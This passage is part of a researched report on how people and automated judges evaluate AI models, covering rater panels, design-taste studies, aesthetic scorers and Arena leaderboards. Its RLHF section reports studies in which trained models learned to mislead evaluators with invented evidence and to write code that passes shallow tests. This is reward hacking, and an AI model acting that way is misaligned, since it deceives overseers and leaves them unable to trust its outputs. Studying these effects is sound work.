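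More recent work suggests that people will even vouch for the accuracy of a text they rejected. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 Prolific raters to choose the better of two AI responses and then explain the choice on a separate page. Four times per person, that page secretly showed the rejected response instead. The raters noticed only 9% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One rater, asked to compare explanations of why people call Lucifer the morning star, picked a sensible response about the planet Venus. When the page showed the rejected response, which called Lucifer itself a planet, the rater praised its "specific and accurate information".

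This shows that a plausible written reason is poor evidence that someone has checked anything. It does not prove that the original votes were arbitrary, because the raters could no longer see the two responses side by side, and some wrote explanations that fitted their real choice without reporting the swap.

### Training on approval can make errors more convincing

Developers train many models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the developer adjusts the first model so that its outputs get higher predicted ratings. If people overlook a kind of error, the training can reward outputs that contain it.

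*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens with ordinary training methods. One model answered questions about a long passage, choosing between two possible answers and arguing for its choice. Another wrote programs. The researchers compared each model before and after RLHF on 250 questions. They hired 35 experienced readers to judge the answers about passages, with three minutes per question, and ten students who knew the programming language to judge the programs, with ten minutes per question. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it changed the evaluators' judgements a lot.

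| Task and source of the training signal | Change in approval | Evaluators' judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, trained on ratings of similar answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, trained on votes from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, trained to pass two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | +18.3 points |

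In the first row, evaluators did worse than if they had guessed at random between the two answers. The trained model had become better at defending wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with consistent but untrue arguments. The programming result has a simpler explanation. The students typically ran about two easy tests on each program, and the researchers had deliberately chosen a training signal that resembled this habit. The trained model then produced more programs that passed the students' tests but failed on harder cases. Its code was also less readable.

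The models were small even for 2024, and evaluators had only three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around a quarter of an hour to read. They might have done better with more time, though many rater panels allow only seconds.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found a similar side effect in what models write. RLHF increased the share of responses with a perfect evaluator rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On a test about political neutrality, vague "weasel words" increased by 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%. True but misleading statements and unverified claims each increased by about 4%. These figures don't show how many readers the language would fool.

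If the developer trained the release candidate on ratings from people much like the panel, the panel will tend to miss the same errors that the training rewarded, so it is not an independent check. The candidate may then win more comparisons simply because it has become more persuasive, just as it may win by flattering people or writing longer answers.

### Who are the raters, and what does their average mean?

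Petrova and colleagues recruited similar numbers of people from each of 22 groups, defined by country and either age, ethnicity or political affiliation. Age made the biggest difference. A model's rank within a group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, ranked first in the United States and second in Britain among people aged 18 to 34. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain.

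Some of this movement is probably noise. Each group made between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, so each of the 28 models appeared in only about 130 to 190 on average, and many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. But the ethnic and political groups were of similar size and their rankings moved much less, which suggests that the age difference is real. The study doesn't show how people outside the two countries would have voted, or whether education or income matters.

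Because of differences like these, the make-up of a panel can decide which model wins. Suppose a new model wins 65% of comparisons among people under 35 and 45% among everyone older. If half the panel is under 35, its win rate is 55%. If only a fifth is, the win rate falls to 49%. Petrova and colleagues weight the groups to match census data, and a developer can weight them to match the product's users. Each large group's result is still worth checking, because no weighted average can describe both the people who like a model and the people who don't.

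People also disagree for reasons unrelated to age or background. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used requests with no single right answer. For each of 500 pairs of responses, 25 people voted on which was better, and a further 750 responses were each scored 25 times. Voters often split, yet average scores were often similar, so people could find several quite different responses about equally good.

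A win rate near 50% can therefore mean two things. Users may not care much which response they get, in which case the developer can choose the cheaper model. Or half of them may strongly want a playful reply and the other half a plain one, in which case replacing one model with the other will annoy a lot of people. Votes alone can't distinguish these cases, but asking whether each preference is strong or weak, as Jiang and colleagues did, is an easy way to find out.

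Detecting a split on any particular pair also takes more than a few votes. Jiang and colleagues note that existing data sets typically have only about three annotators per item. Three people choosing at random between two outputs would all agree one time in four, so a unanimous vote of three is weak evidence that other people would agree.

### Raters who hurry, guess or ask a chatbot

Many panels pay a fixed amount per task, so raters earn more per hour if they read less. Clark and colleagues paid $1.25 for five passages, based on an estimated wage of $10 an hour. That allows about 90 seconds to read each passage, judge it and write an explanation. Across all their experiments, they rejected 18.6% of participants, for reasons such as giving explanations that were too vague or copied from the task.

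Some raters now hand the work to an AI model. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reported for the news site 404 Media that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for doing this. Cox spoke to three people who worked on OpenAI projects and saw internal documents, one of which indicated that the projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors. One of the three said that people get caught "all the time". Another admitted using AI, saying they had "felt no joy in the work" and had needed a little boost. This contractor shared what they said was a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

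An earlier article, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), describes what some of these contractors do. They read a real prompt from a ChatGPT user, summarise what they think the person wants, and then rate and criticise several responses. Their work is meant to improve the model rather than to decide whether to release it. But it is similar to a rater panel's work, and a bored or hurried person would find the same shortcut.

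Two of the three contractors worked for Mercor, a company that recruits people for AI training. A spokesperson told Cox that Mercor's contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that the company immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. OpenAI declined to comment on the firings, according to the part of the article quoted in Slashdot's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired For Using AI To Train the AI* (2026). Nobody has published a figure for the share of ratings affected. The accounts come from a few anonymous workers, and those caught may be a small fraction of the workers who use language models this way.

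Cox also quotes a fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies and either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst output. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of others were also rating. Such voting does moderate damage to a panel's win rate. If one voter in ten chooses at random or always taps the left picture, a real win rate of 57% falls to about 56%, and the developer needs about 490 independent votes instead of 400 to detect the lead. If that tenth always votes for the output an attentive rater would reject, the win rate falls to 55.6% and the developer needs about 620.

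Raters who copy a chatbot's verdict are a bigger problem, because their errors don't cancel out. Suppose people are evenly split between two models, but a fifth of the raters consult the same chatbot, which prefers the new model in 70% of pairs. The new model's win rate would be 54%, and recruiting more raters of the same kind would only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer. Software that weights raters by reliability could increase the bias, since raters who copy the same chatbot will agree with each other unusually often.

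### Which remedies work?

A short training session helps a little. Clark and colleagues repeated their GPT-3 experiment with 1,170 new people and three kinds of training. People answered correctly 52% of the time after reading written advice on what to look for, 53% after practicing on pairs of human and machine texts, and 55% after practicing on three passages, each followed by the correct answer and an explanation. Only the three-passage practice produced a statistically significant improvement overall, and even it produced none for stories, news or recipes taken separately. After that practice, half of the reasons people gave for their answers concerned content, about twice the earlier share, but agreement between raters stayed close to zero.

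Clark and colleagues also recommend asking raters to explain their decisions, to check that they understood the question and are judging what the researcher intended. But these explanations are not always reliable. When Wu swapped responses, raters defended choices they had never made, in explanations as long as those for their real choices.

Wen and colleagues paid readers $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one, but training the model still made readers much easier to mislead. Giving readers more time is a more promising remedy than paying them for accuracy, since the answer key for those passages came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. But the researchers did not test whether readers without a time limit would still be misled by the trained model's arguments. Giving more time to the people whose ratings are used for training is also not enough. The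 ratings behind the first row of the table came from people with no time limit, and acceptance of wrong answers still rose by 24 points.

Telling raters to check facts does not ensure that they will. Hosking and colleagues asked raters to use Google or Wikipedia, but the raters still missed most of the errors. A likely reason is lack of time. Raters received £0.60 for checking two responses for seven kinds of error, and their median earnings were over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. That is too little time to look up every claim in two product descriptions. A developer who wants raters to check sources has to pay them for more time per output, which probably means checking far fewer outputs.

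Narrower questions help when the answer is visible in the output. Raters answer "Does the response refuse a reasonable request?" more consistently than "Is the response factually incorrect?", because they can answer the first just by reading the response. Asking about specific errors can also affect the overall mark. When Hosking and colleagues had raters check for specific errors first, the overall mark was more closely related to nearly every kind of error than when other raters gave only the mark. A developer who adds a checklist therefore can't safely compare the new overall scores with earlier ones.

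Asking raters about a specific quality is little use if their conversations never touch on it. In the HUMAINE study, participants declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety in 65% of comparisons. Most had used the models to look up information on subjects such as sport or cooking, and may never have seen either model in a situation that tested its ethics. Petrova and colleagues suggest giving people specific scenarios, such as asking for high-stakes advice, but haven't yet tested this.

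There is less evidence on how to stop raters from using AI. In the HUMAINE study, an AI model monitored the conversations for one-word messages, repeated text and other signs of low effort. The researchers removed anyone who received three warnings, less than 1.6% of participants. Like hidden check items, this monitoring catches people who barely take part but not those who ask a chatbot for the verdict. Cox reports that people who review other contractors' work on the OpenAI projects are not allowed to use AI detection tools, because the instructions describe them as unreliable. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, typical AI punctuation and work finished suspiciously fast, and they must judge the overall pattern rather than any single clue. They also cannot tell contractors what made them suspicious, since that would make AI use easier to hide. These signs are much more useful when raters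 have to write something than when they only tap on one of two pictures.

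## What do artists, designers and other chosen judges add?

A careful rater can still miss a fault in a picture if they lack the knowledge needed to see it. Nicole Brichtova of the Nano Banana team told Sequoia Capital about an internal demo in which she uploaded a photo of herself and asked the model to put her on the red carpet. It was the first model to produce a picture that looked like her. Her colleagues were much less excited, and saw what she meant only after a couple of weeks, once they had tried it with photos of their own.

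Brichtova says people can't judge a likeness of someone they don't know. A stranger might accept a picture that its subject would reject because parts of the face are slightly off, so team members now rate pictures of themselves. Her colleague Hansa Srinivasan added that people can also judge faces they see often, such as a close colleague's.

A development team is small, may not include many ages or skin tones, and has an interest in the result. Neither Brichtova nor Srinivasan gave any figures. A developer could reduce some of these problems by paying outside raters to upload their own photos, since the judges would still know the faces, which is essential.

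Google also had artists and executives inside the company play with the model. Brichtova described this as the start of community testing, which Google used alongside formal human evaluation and "eyeballing" of results by different people. Google also entered the model under a code name in an anonymous public vote, according to its *How Nano Banana got its name*. Brichtova said that a benchmark might show a 10% improvement without conveying what people could now do, such as restore a family photo they had cut up as a child. The artists' impressions helped the team explain why the model was good, but they weren't an independent test of whether it was good.

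### Ten designers and nine criteria

TASTE, a design study that Zhu and colleagues released in May 2026, shows much more precisely what professionals agree on. Ten designers with 4 to 10 years of experience judged designs from FLUX.2 max, GPT Image 1.5, Nano Banana 2 and Seedream 5.0 Lite.

Every prompt stated the purpose and audience of the design. Prompts for one group of five designers also described the style, and this group judged overall preference, mood, visual hierarchy (whether the eye goes to the important things first), colour harmony and the craft of the typography. Prompts for the other five described the layout and contents, and this group judged overall preference and whether the colours, the positions of objects and the text matched the request. Each group had 80 separate prompts for each criterion, making 720 in total, and the study collected 21,600 comparisons.

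To measure agreement, the researchers turned each designer's six comparisons per prompt into a ranking of the four images. They then calculated Kendall's tau for every two designers. Tau is the number of image pairs the two put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by six. Two designers who agree on four pairs and disagree on two score 0.33. Random rankings average 0, and identical rankings score 1. The last column of the table converts tau into the share of pairs on which two designers agreed.

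| Criterion | Average tau | Pairs on which two designers agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Text matches the request | 0.224 | 61% |
| Positions match the request | 0.182 | 59% |
| Overall preference (layout group) | 0.163 | 58% |
| Overall preference (style group) | 0.159 | 58% |
| Mood and tone | 0.147 | 57% |
| Colours match the request | 0.144 | 57% |
| Visual hierarchy | 0.128 | 56% |
| Craft of the typography | 0.119 | 56% |
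| Colour harmony | 0.103 | 55% |

All of these rates are closer to the 50% expected by chance than to the 71% among the professionals who compared office work for OpenAI. A developer who asks one designer to choose between two posters therefore learns little about which one another designer would choose.

The designers agreed most about text and least about colour harmony. That gap is too large to be chance, but the criteria in between are too close to rank. On the two typography criteria, designers agreed more about whether the requested words were present and correctly spelled than about whether the lettering was well chosen and spaced. A different group judged each of these criteria, but designers within each group agreed equally often on overall preference, so the difference probably comes from the question.

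Zhu and colleagues tested whether the ratings were just noise by comparing them with what five people ranking at random would produce. Five random raters would be unanimous on about 6% of image pairs and split three to two on about 63%. The designers were unanimous on 17% and split three to two on 47%. With 4,320 pairs, chance can't explain that difference, and the researchers could rule out random rating for each of the nine criteria separately.

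Zhu and colleagues also looked for loops, where most designers prefer image A to B, B to C, and C to A. Random rankings would produce a loop on about 21% of prompts, and the designers' rankings produced one on 6% to 15%, depending on the criterion. The researchers conclude that the designers share a weak common taste, with individual variation, and do not form camps with opposite tastes. The claim about camps is doubtful, because if three designers always ranked the images one way and the other two always ranked them the opposite way, the majority would always follow the three and there would be no loops.

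The designers often disagreed about faults. In the two overall-preference tasks, they marked whether each image contained "hallucinations", elements that the request didn't call for. Their agreement was slightly lower than on the rankings, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.14 in one task and 0.17 in the other. One designer found major hallucinations in 3% of images and another in 26%. Most of the disagreement was over whether an image had a minor fault or none, so a clearer definition might help.

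### Could a model stand in for the designers?

Zhu and colleagues compared nine automatic judges with the majority choice of the five designers. Six were general models that accept images, and three were scorers built to rate pictures. Guessing would match the majority 50% of the time. The best judge, a scorer called HPSv2.1 trained on over 640,000 human comparisons, matched it 54.3% of the time, and the worst matched it 49.9% of the time.

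Much of the general models' trouble came from being influenced by where the images appeared. When the researchers swapped the two images, the steadiest model chose the same position again, rather than the same image, on 44% of pairs, and the least steady did so on 87%. The researchers counted these answers as ties. On the remaining pairs, the models agreed with the designers 55% to 66% of the time. The nine models didn't include any of the leading commercial ones, which may do better.

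The researchers trained a small model on the designers' choices, and it scored 61.1%. They compare this with a ceiling of 74.1%, the rate at which a single designer matches the majority, and conclude that there is a lot of room for improvement. But that ceiling counts each designer's own vote as part of the majority, so even random votes would score 69%. Comparing each designer only with the other four, and counting a tie as half, gives about 60% from the published vote splits. The trained model may therefore already predict the panel about as well as another designer would. Its score is probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose it from several versions using the same test data.

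The recalculated ceiling also makes the other judges' results look less bad. If a designer can match colleagues only about 60% of the time, 54.3% is still poor, but it reflects some of the limited agreement among designers.

### Do experts see more, or do they want different things?

To measure what expert judges add, a researcher would have to show the same images to experts and to ordinary people, with the same question and the same time to answer. *PrefGen* (Mo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes fairly close. It presents a system that adapts pictures to a person's taste, and two panels compared that system's output with that of six others. Fifteen people with experience in design and aesthetic evaluation preferred the new system's pictures more than 63% of the time against each of the other systems. Fifty participants recruited through Prolific preferred them in 79% to 97% of comparisons,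 depending on the other system.

Both panels favoured the same system, but the crowd did so by a wider margin. Mo and colleagues suggest that crowd workers judge quickly and go by obvious features such as colour, which would exaggerate a visible difference in style. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, and they don't report whether the two panels saw the same images. The experts saw examples of what a user had liked and chose the picture that suited that user better, not the one they liked themselves, so the result is weak evidence of whether experts and crowds share tastes.

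In another of their experiments, ten experts looked at pictures that a person had liked and disliked, then guessed which of two new pictures that person preferred. The experts were right 57.6% of the time for real users, compared with 98.7% for simulated users, whom the researchers had given fixed lists of likes and dislikes. A designer's approval is therefore weak evidence that a particular customer will be pleased.

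The view that experts and crowds diverge is better supported by argument than by measurement. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026) warns that popularity and expert judgement can differ sharply on material that provokes outrage or is stuffed with search terms, but doesn't test this. *UI-Bench* (2025), a comparison of tools that build apps, used designers partly because early votes can influence later ones in open voting. It cites an experiment in which a single early upvote raised a post's final score by about 25%. That is a good reason to hide other people's votes, but a developer can also do that with a panel of ordinary people.

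The careful checkers in Hosking's study found more factual errors in text than paid raters did, though extra effort may explain this as much as skill. Professionals do notice and name particular faults in designs. For *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) collected about 15,000 judgements from 28 creative professionals on images, videos, web pages and desktop apps. The judges largely agreed when text was illegible or the visual hierarchy was broken, but relied on taste when everything worked. One reviewer found a jewellery advertisement "editorial and stylish", while another thought the same image was heavy and looked cheap.

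Agreement among experts therefore depends heavily on what faults there are to find. Hopkins and colleagues measured it on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). For advertising images, it rose from 0.35 at the stage of first ideas to 0.55 at the stage of final corrections, when reviewers talked much more about typography. For web pages, it fell from 0.48 to 0.33, because by the last stage every model's page was acceptable and reviewers chose the one they liked. Low agreement among experts can mean that the models have become good, which may partly explain the TASTE results too. But Hopkins and colleagues had no panel of ordinary people, so they can't show that non-experts would have missed the illegible text.

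Contra, a network of freelance creative professionals, supplied the judges for both studies, and its staff helped write both papers. Another network might attract designers with different habits.

### What developers do with expert opinions

The simplest way to use expert judgments is as scores, preferably a separate one for each quality. When reviewers rated final corrections to advertising images from 1 to 5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image scored 4.03 for following the prompt and Seedream 4.5 scored 4.00. For visual appeal, they scored 2.97 and 3.90. A single average would have hidden that the two models differed only in visual appeal. Researchers can also claim more than their scores support. Hopkins and colleagues write that no model led at every stage in any field, but in their own results Gemini 3 Pro Image came first at all three stages for brand images.

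Developers can learn what to fix from written criticism. Google's video model Veo 3.1 won 61% of comparisons at the stage of first ideas, but its score for following the prompt fell from 3.84 to 2.78 by the stage of final corrections. The score didn't show why, but reviewers explained in their comments that they had asked for small edits and the model had added new things to the video. The researchers had an AI model sort the 3,675 comments by theme, then went back over the originals themselves. In Wu's experiment, ordinary raters defended choices they hadn't made, which is a reason to trust comments about visible faults more than explanations of taste.

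Developers can also use expert choices to train models. Midjourney trains on votes from large numbers of its users, whereas the start-up Krea tuned Flux Krea, a version of the image model Flux, to its own team's taste. According to Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, Krea's team argued that averaging people's preferences produces a compromise that pleases nobody. The team also wanted pictures without "the AI feel". Zhu and colleagues similarly propose using their small trained model to pick the best of several pictures or as a training signal, but they haven't shown that this would produce better designs.

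Award juries provide another kind of expert choice. In *DesignTaste*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 403 design briefs from award-winning posters, packaging, books and other works, and gave them to six image models, including newer ones than those in TASTE. All six scored below the award winners for originality, and only one, ArtArk, scored above them overall. But an AI judge scored both the winners and the models' images, and ArtArk's account hosts the benchmark's code and data. Until designers have judged the same pictures, the results are weak evidence about the models' originality or ArtArk's overall quality.

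Experts could also persuade a developer to hold back a release, but the effect of internal expert testing on Google's decision to release Nano Banana isn't documented. The only account of that testing is the team's own, and Brichtova described artists and executives trying the model but didn't mention anyone having the power to stop its release. Outsiders can check much more in the two design studies, because the researchers describe their procedures and have released their data.

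### Does one standard of beauty narrow what a model can make?

Guo and colleagues object that a model trained on general human preferences may impose one group's idea of a good picture on people who asked for something else. They argue that artists sometimes want an ugly, blurred or miserable picture, and that a model should then make one. Much art that people now admire looked wrong to its first audiences.

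They tested the claim with 300 ordinary image captions. An AI model rewrote each caption to ask for qualities that raters usually mark down. In one, a red double-decker bus became barely visible in a dim, lonely street. Ten image models then each made one picture from the original caption and one from the rewritten caption. Another AI model decided which picture fitted the rewritten caption better.

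The clearest failure was DanceFlux, a version of Flux trained partly to score well on HPSv2.1, the scorer that matched the TASTE designers 54.3% of the time. DanceFlux largely kept making attractive images, and in about 64% of cases its picture for the rewritten request fitted that request no better than its ordinary picture did.

Guo and colleagues also tested the scorers that developers use to train image models. Given the rewritten request and both pictures, HPSv3, a successor to HPSv2.1, chose the better match only 38% of the time. BLIP, an older image-text matching program not trained on human preferences, chose correctly 97% of the time. The requests were therefore simple enough for a program to match to the right picture, but HPSv3 scored beautiful pictures higher even when the user had asked for the opposite.

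The scorers also did badly with real art. HPSv3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, whereas attractive AI-generated pictures typically get 10 to 15. These scorers were trained mainly on photographs and AI-generated images, with little traditional art, so the low score is weaker evidence against them than it first appears. Guo and colleagues reply that, whatever the reason for the low scores, a model trained on them will still learn to avoid those styles.

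An AI judge produced the answer key, but its verdicts agreed well with people's (0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Guo and colleagues compared three image models before and after aesthetic training. After the training, two followed the rewritten requests significantly less often, and the third showed no significant drop. Flux Krea did best of the Flux models, possibly because it started from a rawer version of Flux rather than because it was trained on a small team's taste.

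Nano Banana is the most important exception. Its ordinary pictures scored highly for beauty, yet it also did best at making unattractive pictures on request. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this and use it to argue that developers don't have to choose between beauty and following such requests. The result also limits their case, because attractive pictures don't by themselves show that a model fails to follow the user's request. Training hard towards one scorer can cause that failure, as it did with DanceFlux.

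Defenders of a common standard can argue that a model should produce a clear, pleasant picture by default because most people want one. Guo and colleagues accept a default as long as an explicit request overrides it. They answer the complaint that they requested technical defects rather than art by saying that only one of the qualities they tested, lack of clarity, could count as a defect, and that photographers sometimes blur pictures deliberately. They also dispute the argument that aesthetic training keeps users safe, saying that a sad or grotesque picture isn't dangerous merely because it is unpleasant.

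Hopkins and colleagues suggest that developers should train the model to always meet the standards professionals agree on, such as legible text, and that the model should follow the user's direction where professionals differ. This fits the pattern in TASTE, although the designers' disagreement over hallucinations shows that it isn't always obvious which standards are shared.

Personalised models give up the common standard altogether. Mo and colleagues' system takes 6 to 14 pictures that a person has marked as liked or disliked, works out the person's taste and uses it alongside the prompt. Someone who likes muted greens and visible brushstrokes gets them without asking. Both panels preferred the results, as described above, but the system learned mostly from about 50,000 simulated users. With real users, the part that predicts which of two pictures a person would like was right only 53%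 of the time, which is worse than the experts. The researchers also removed images that clashed with widely shared preferences when they prepared their data from real users, but a personalised model would have to get choices about such images right to answer Guo and colleagues.

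## What do public blind-voting sites measure?

Before releasing Nano Banana, Google tested it in a public vote on Arena. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the site in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later renamed it LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better answer. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes made while the models are anonymous count towards the rankings. Arena turns these votes into Bradley-Terry scores, as a developer would with votes from a rater panel.

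### Who votes, and on what?

With a paid panel, the developer chooses the prompts, the question and the people. Arena's visitors bring their own prompts, decide for themselves what "better" means, and are compensated only with free use of the models. One advantage is that visitors know what they want. Someone who asks for a birthday poem for a sister knows what the poem should be like, whereas the people who judged preference in Rapidata's study never saw the prompt. Another is that visitors can't earn more money by reading less.

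But nobody knows which population the visitors represent. Arena describes them as a global community of enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, which is too vague to weight them by age or country as Petrova and colleagues did. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) says that the site's users lean towards software developers. It cites a count across 33,000 released conversations that found dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer.

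The mix of prompts also changes. Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a model that was good at Russian could have gained points in that time without improving. Many prompts are repeats. When Singh and colleagues removed duplicates and near-duplicates from about 197,000 conversations, they lost a fifth of the prompts on average. Arena says about 70% of each month's prompts are fresh, and offers this as proof that developers can't prepare for them. That still leaves about 30% that aren't fresh, which is not far from Singh and colleagues' figure, and a developer who knows even a fifth of the questions in advance has a considerable advantage.

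Arena uses filters to clean its voting data. A limit on very common prompts, introduced in July 2025, removes about 10% of votes, according to the site's *Leaderboard Changelog*. Another filter discards conversations in which the visitor tries to make a model reveal its identity, and a third excludes people whose voting looks arbitrary.

### The nano-banana vote

Developers can enter a model under a code name before they release it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image appeared on Arena in early August 2025 as "Nano Banana". On 26 August, Fortin, Vernade and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *Introducing Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, our state-of-the-art image model* that it was Google's, and Arena added it to the leaderboards the same day.

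LMArena's *Nano Banana (Gemini 2.5 Flash Image)* reports that the model brought in over 5 million votes, more than 2.5 million of them cast for it. Its 171-point lead in image editing was the largest in the site's history. By the Elo formula used in chess, visitors would have preferred its picture to the runner-up's about 73% of the time. Beebom's *The Mysterious Nano-Banana Image Model is From Google* gives its launch score as 1362.

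With millions of votes, chance has little effect on the result, but the code name may have affected who voted. Google says social media "went bananas" over the model and its name. So many people came to Arena to make pictures that some typed their requests into a part of the site that couldn't produce any, and Arena had to filter those votes out. Visitors looking for nano-banana may have recognised its images and voted for it. This can't explain the whole lead, because if the two models were equally good, a 73% win rate would require nearly half of all voters to recognise nano-banana and choose it every time.

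By 3 December 2025, the model's score on LMArena's *Image Edit Arena* was 1323 ± 4, after 9.3 million votes. Three entries ranked above it, two of them versions of Google's own Gemini 3 Pro Image. The score may have dropped because a broader public was now voting, because the prompts had changed, or because Arena began removing arbitrary voters in September. Developers who quote an Arena score should therefore give its date.

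In its account, Google calls the reaction an early sign of a hit but doesn't mention the score as a condition for release. Despite the model's record lead, Fortin and colleagues wrote on launch day that Google was still working to improve long passages of text, the reliability of likenesses and fine factual details.

### Length, formatting and tone

In 2024 the people who ran the site had a puzzle to explain. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked very high, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than their reputation suggested. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, suspected that visitors were rewarding long, heavily formatted answers. They measured the length of each answer and counted its headings, bold passages and lists. They then added these to the Bradley-Terry fit, a method they call style control. With length alone,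 the formula becomes

ln(odds that A beats B) = ln *a* − ln *b* + *g* × (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Here *a* and *b* are the strengths of the two models, and *g* measures how much voters favour the longer answer. Dividing the length difference by the total length means that 20 extra words matter a lot if the other answer has 20 words and hardly at all if it has 500.

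The software can separate length from strength because the same model writes longer answers to some prompts than to others. If models generally win more often when their answer is longer, *g* rises. Suppose *g* is 0.5 and two models are identical except that one always writes three times as much. The length term is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the wordier model wins 56% of the time. The ordinary fit would give it a lead of about 43 Elo points, while style control would attribute those points to length and show a tie.

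On the real votes, length had by far the largest effect. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and xAI's Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus and Meta's Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first.

Tone also affects votes. In a later analysis, Arena used an AI model to sort answers by tone and found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones slightly more than half the time, probably because some visitors ask a model to insult them for fun. When Arena controlled for tone and emojis as well as format, Grok-3 fell in the ranking and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

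Style control can also correct too much. A worked explanation makes an answer to a maths question longer and better, and style control may treat part of that improvement as an effect of length. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and hope to run randomised trials to measure the effects of length and formatting. The right correction also depends on the task. Arena found that style had different effects on answers based on web searches, so in August 2025 it left the correction off by default for that leaderboard.

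Arena has since used the same technique to correct for other biases. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of ordinary chats with a chosen model into blind comparisons. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat, so Arena added a term to correct for each bias. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, which describes a rival voting service, also controls for loading time.

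### Why the best of several equal models scores too high

Singh and colleagues examined data on 2 million Arena votes and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, a company whose models compete on the site, which they disclosed. They mainly objected that a few large developers could test many variants of a model in private and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in March 2025 alone, shortly before it released Llama 4, 10 from Google between January and March, and none from universities.

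The highest score among several equally good variants tends to be too high, and the average excess grows with the number of variants. Suppose luck makes each score either 10 points too high or 10 points too low, with equal probability. A single variant's score is correct on average. With two variants, the higher score is too low only if both are unlucky, which happens one time in four, so on average it is 5 points too high. With five variants, all of them are unlucky only one time in 32, and the average excess is 9.4 points.

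Real errors follow a bell curve, so a variant can score far too high by luck. If the typical error (the standard error, about half the margin that Arena publishes) is 10 points, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants will score about 20 points too high on average. Those 20 points amount to only about three extra wins in 100 comparisons, but they can move a model up several places in a crowded ranking.

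To test this on the site, Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model twice without telling Arena. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. Arena was right, since with margins of about 21 points, two identical models would score at least this far apart about one time in four. But this doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer who is allowed to choose which score to publish benefits from noise.

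The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Luck alone would produce about that gain if each score had a standard error of around 5 points. A 50-point gain from 20 variants would require scores spread more than five times as widely, which is plausible only if visitors really like some variants more than others. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 38 points apart, somewhat more than luck would usually produce.

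Fresh votes after release gradually remove the part of the gain that comes from luck. If 2,000 pre-release votes put a model 20 points too high, 2,000 unbiased votes after release will roughly halve the error. Later votes don't remove a real difference in appeal, and the two sides disagree most about this part of the gain. Arena thinks it is good if its votes help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues reply that the chosen variant is the one that suits Arena's visitors, who may want different things from the developer's customers.

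### Unequal access to the votes

The second complaint in *The Leaderboard Illusion* was that some developers get much more data from Arena than others. Developers can collect the prompts that visitors send to their models, so models that appear more often bring in more prompts. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received 29.7% between them. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of comparisons, while no model from the start-up Reka ever took part in more than 3.3%.

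Arena replied that it shows the best models more often because visitors prefer them. It also put the share of open models at 40.9%, not the 8.8% it attributed to the researchers. Much of that dispute is about definitions, because the researchers counted fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%. Adding the models with downloadable weights gives 38.6%.

To test whether training on Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena. They then compared the copies with a Meta model on 500 difficult prompts from the site, with an AI judge choosing the winner.

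| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena's difficult prompts | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

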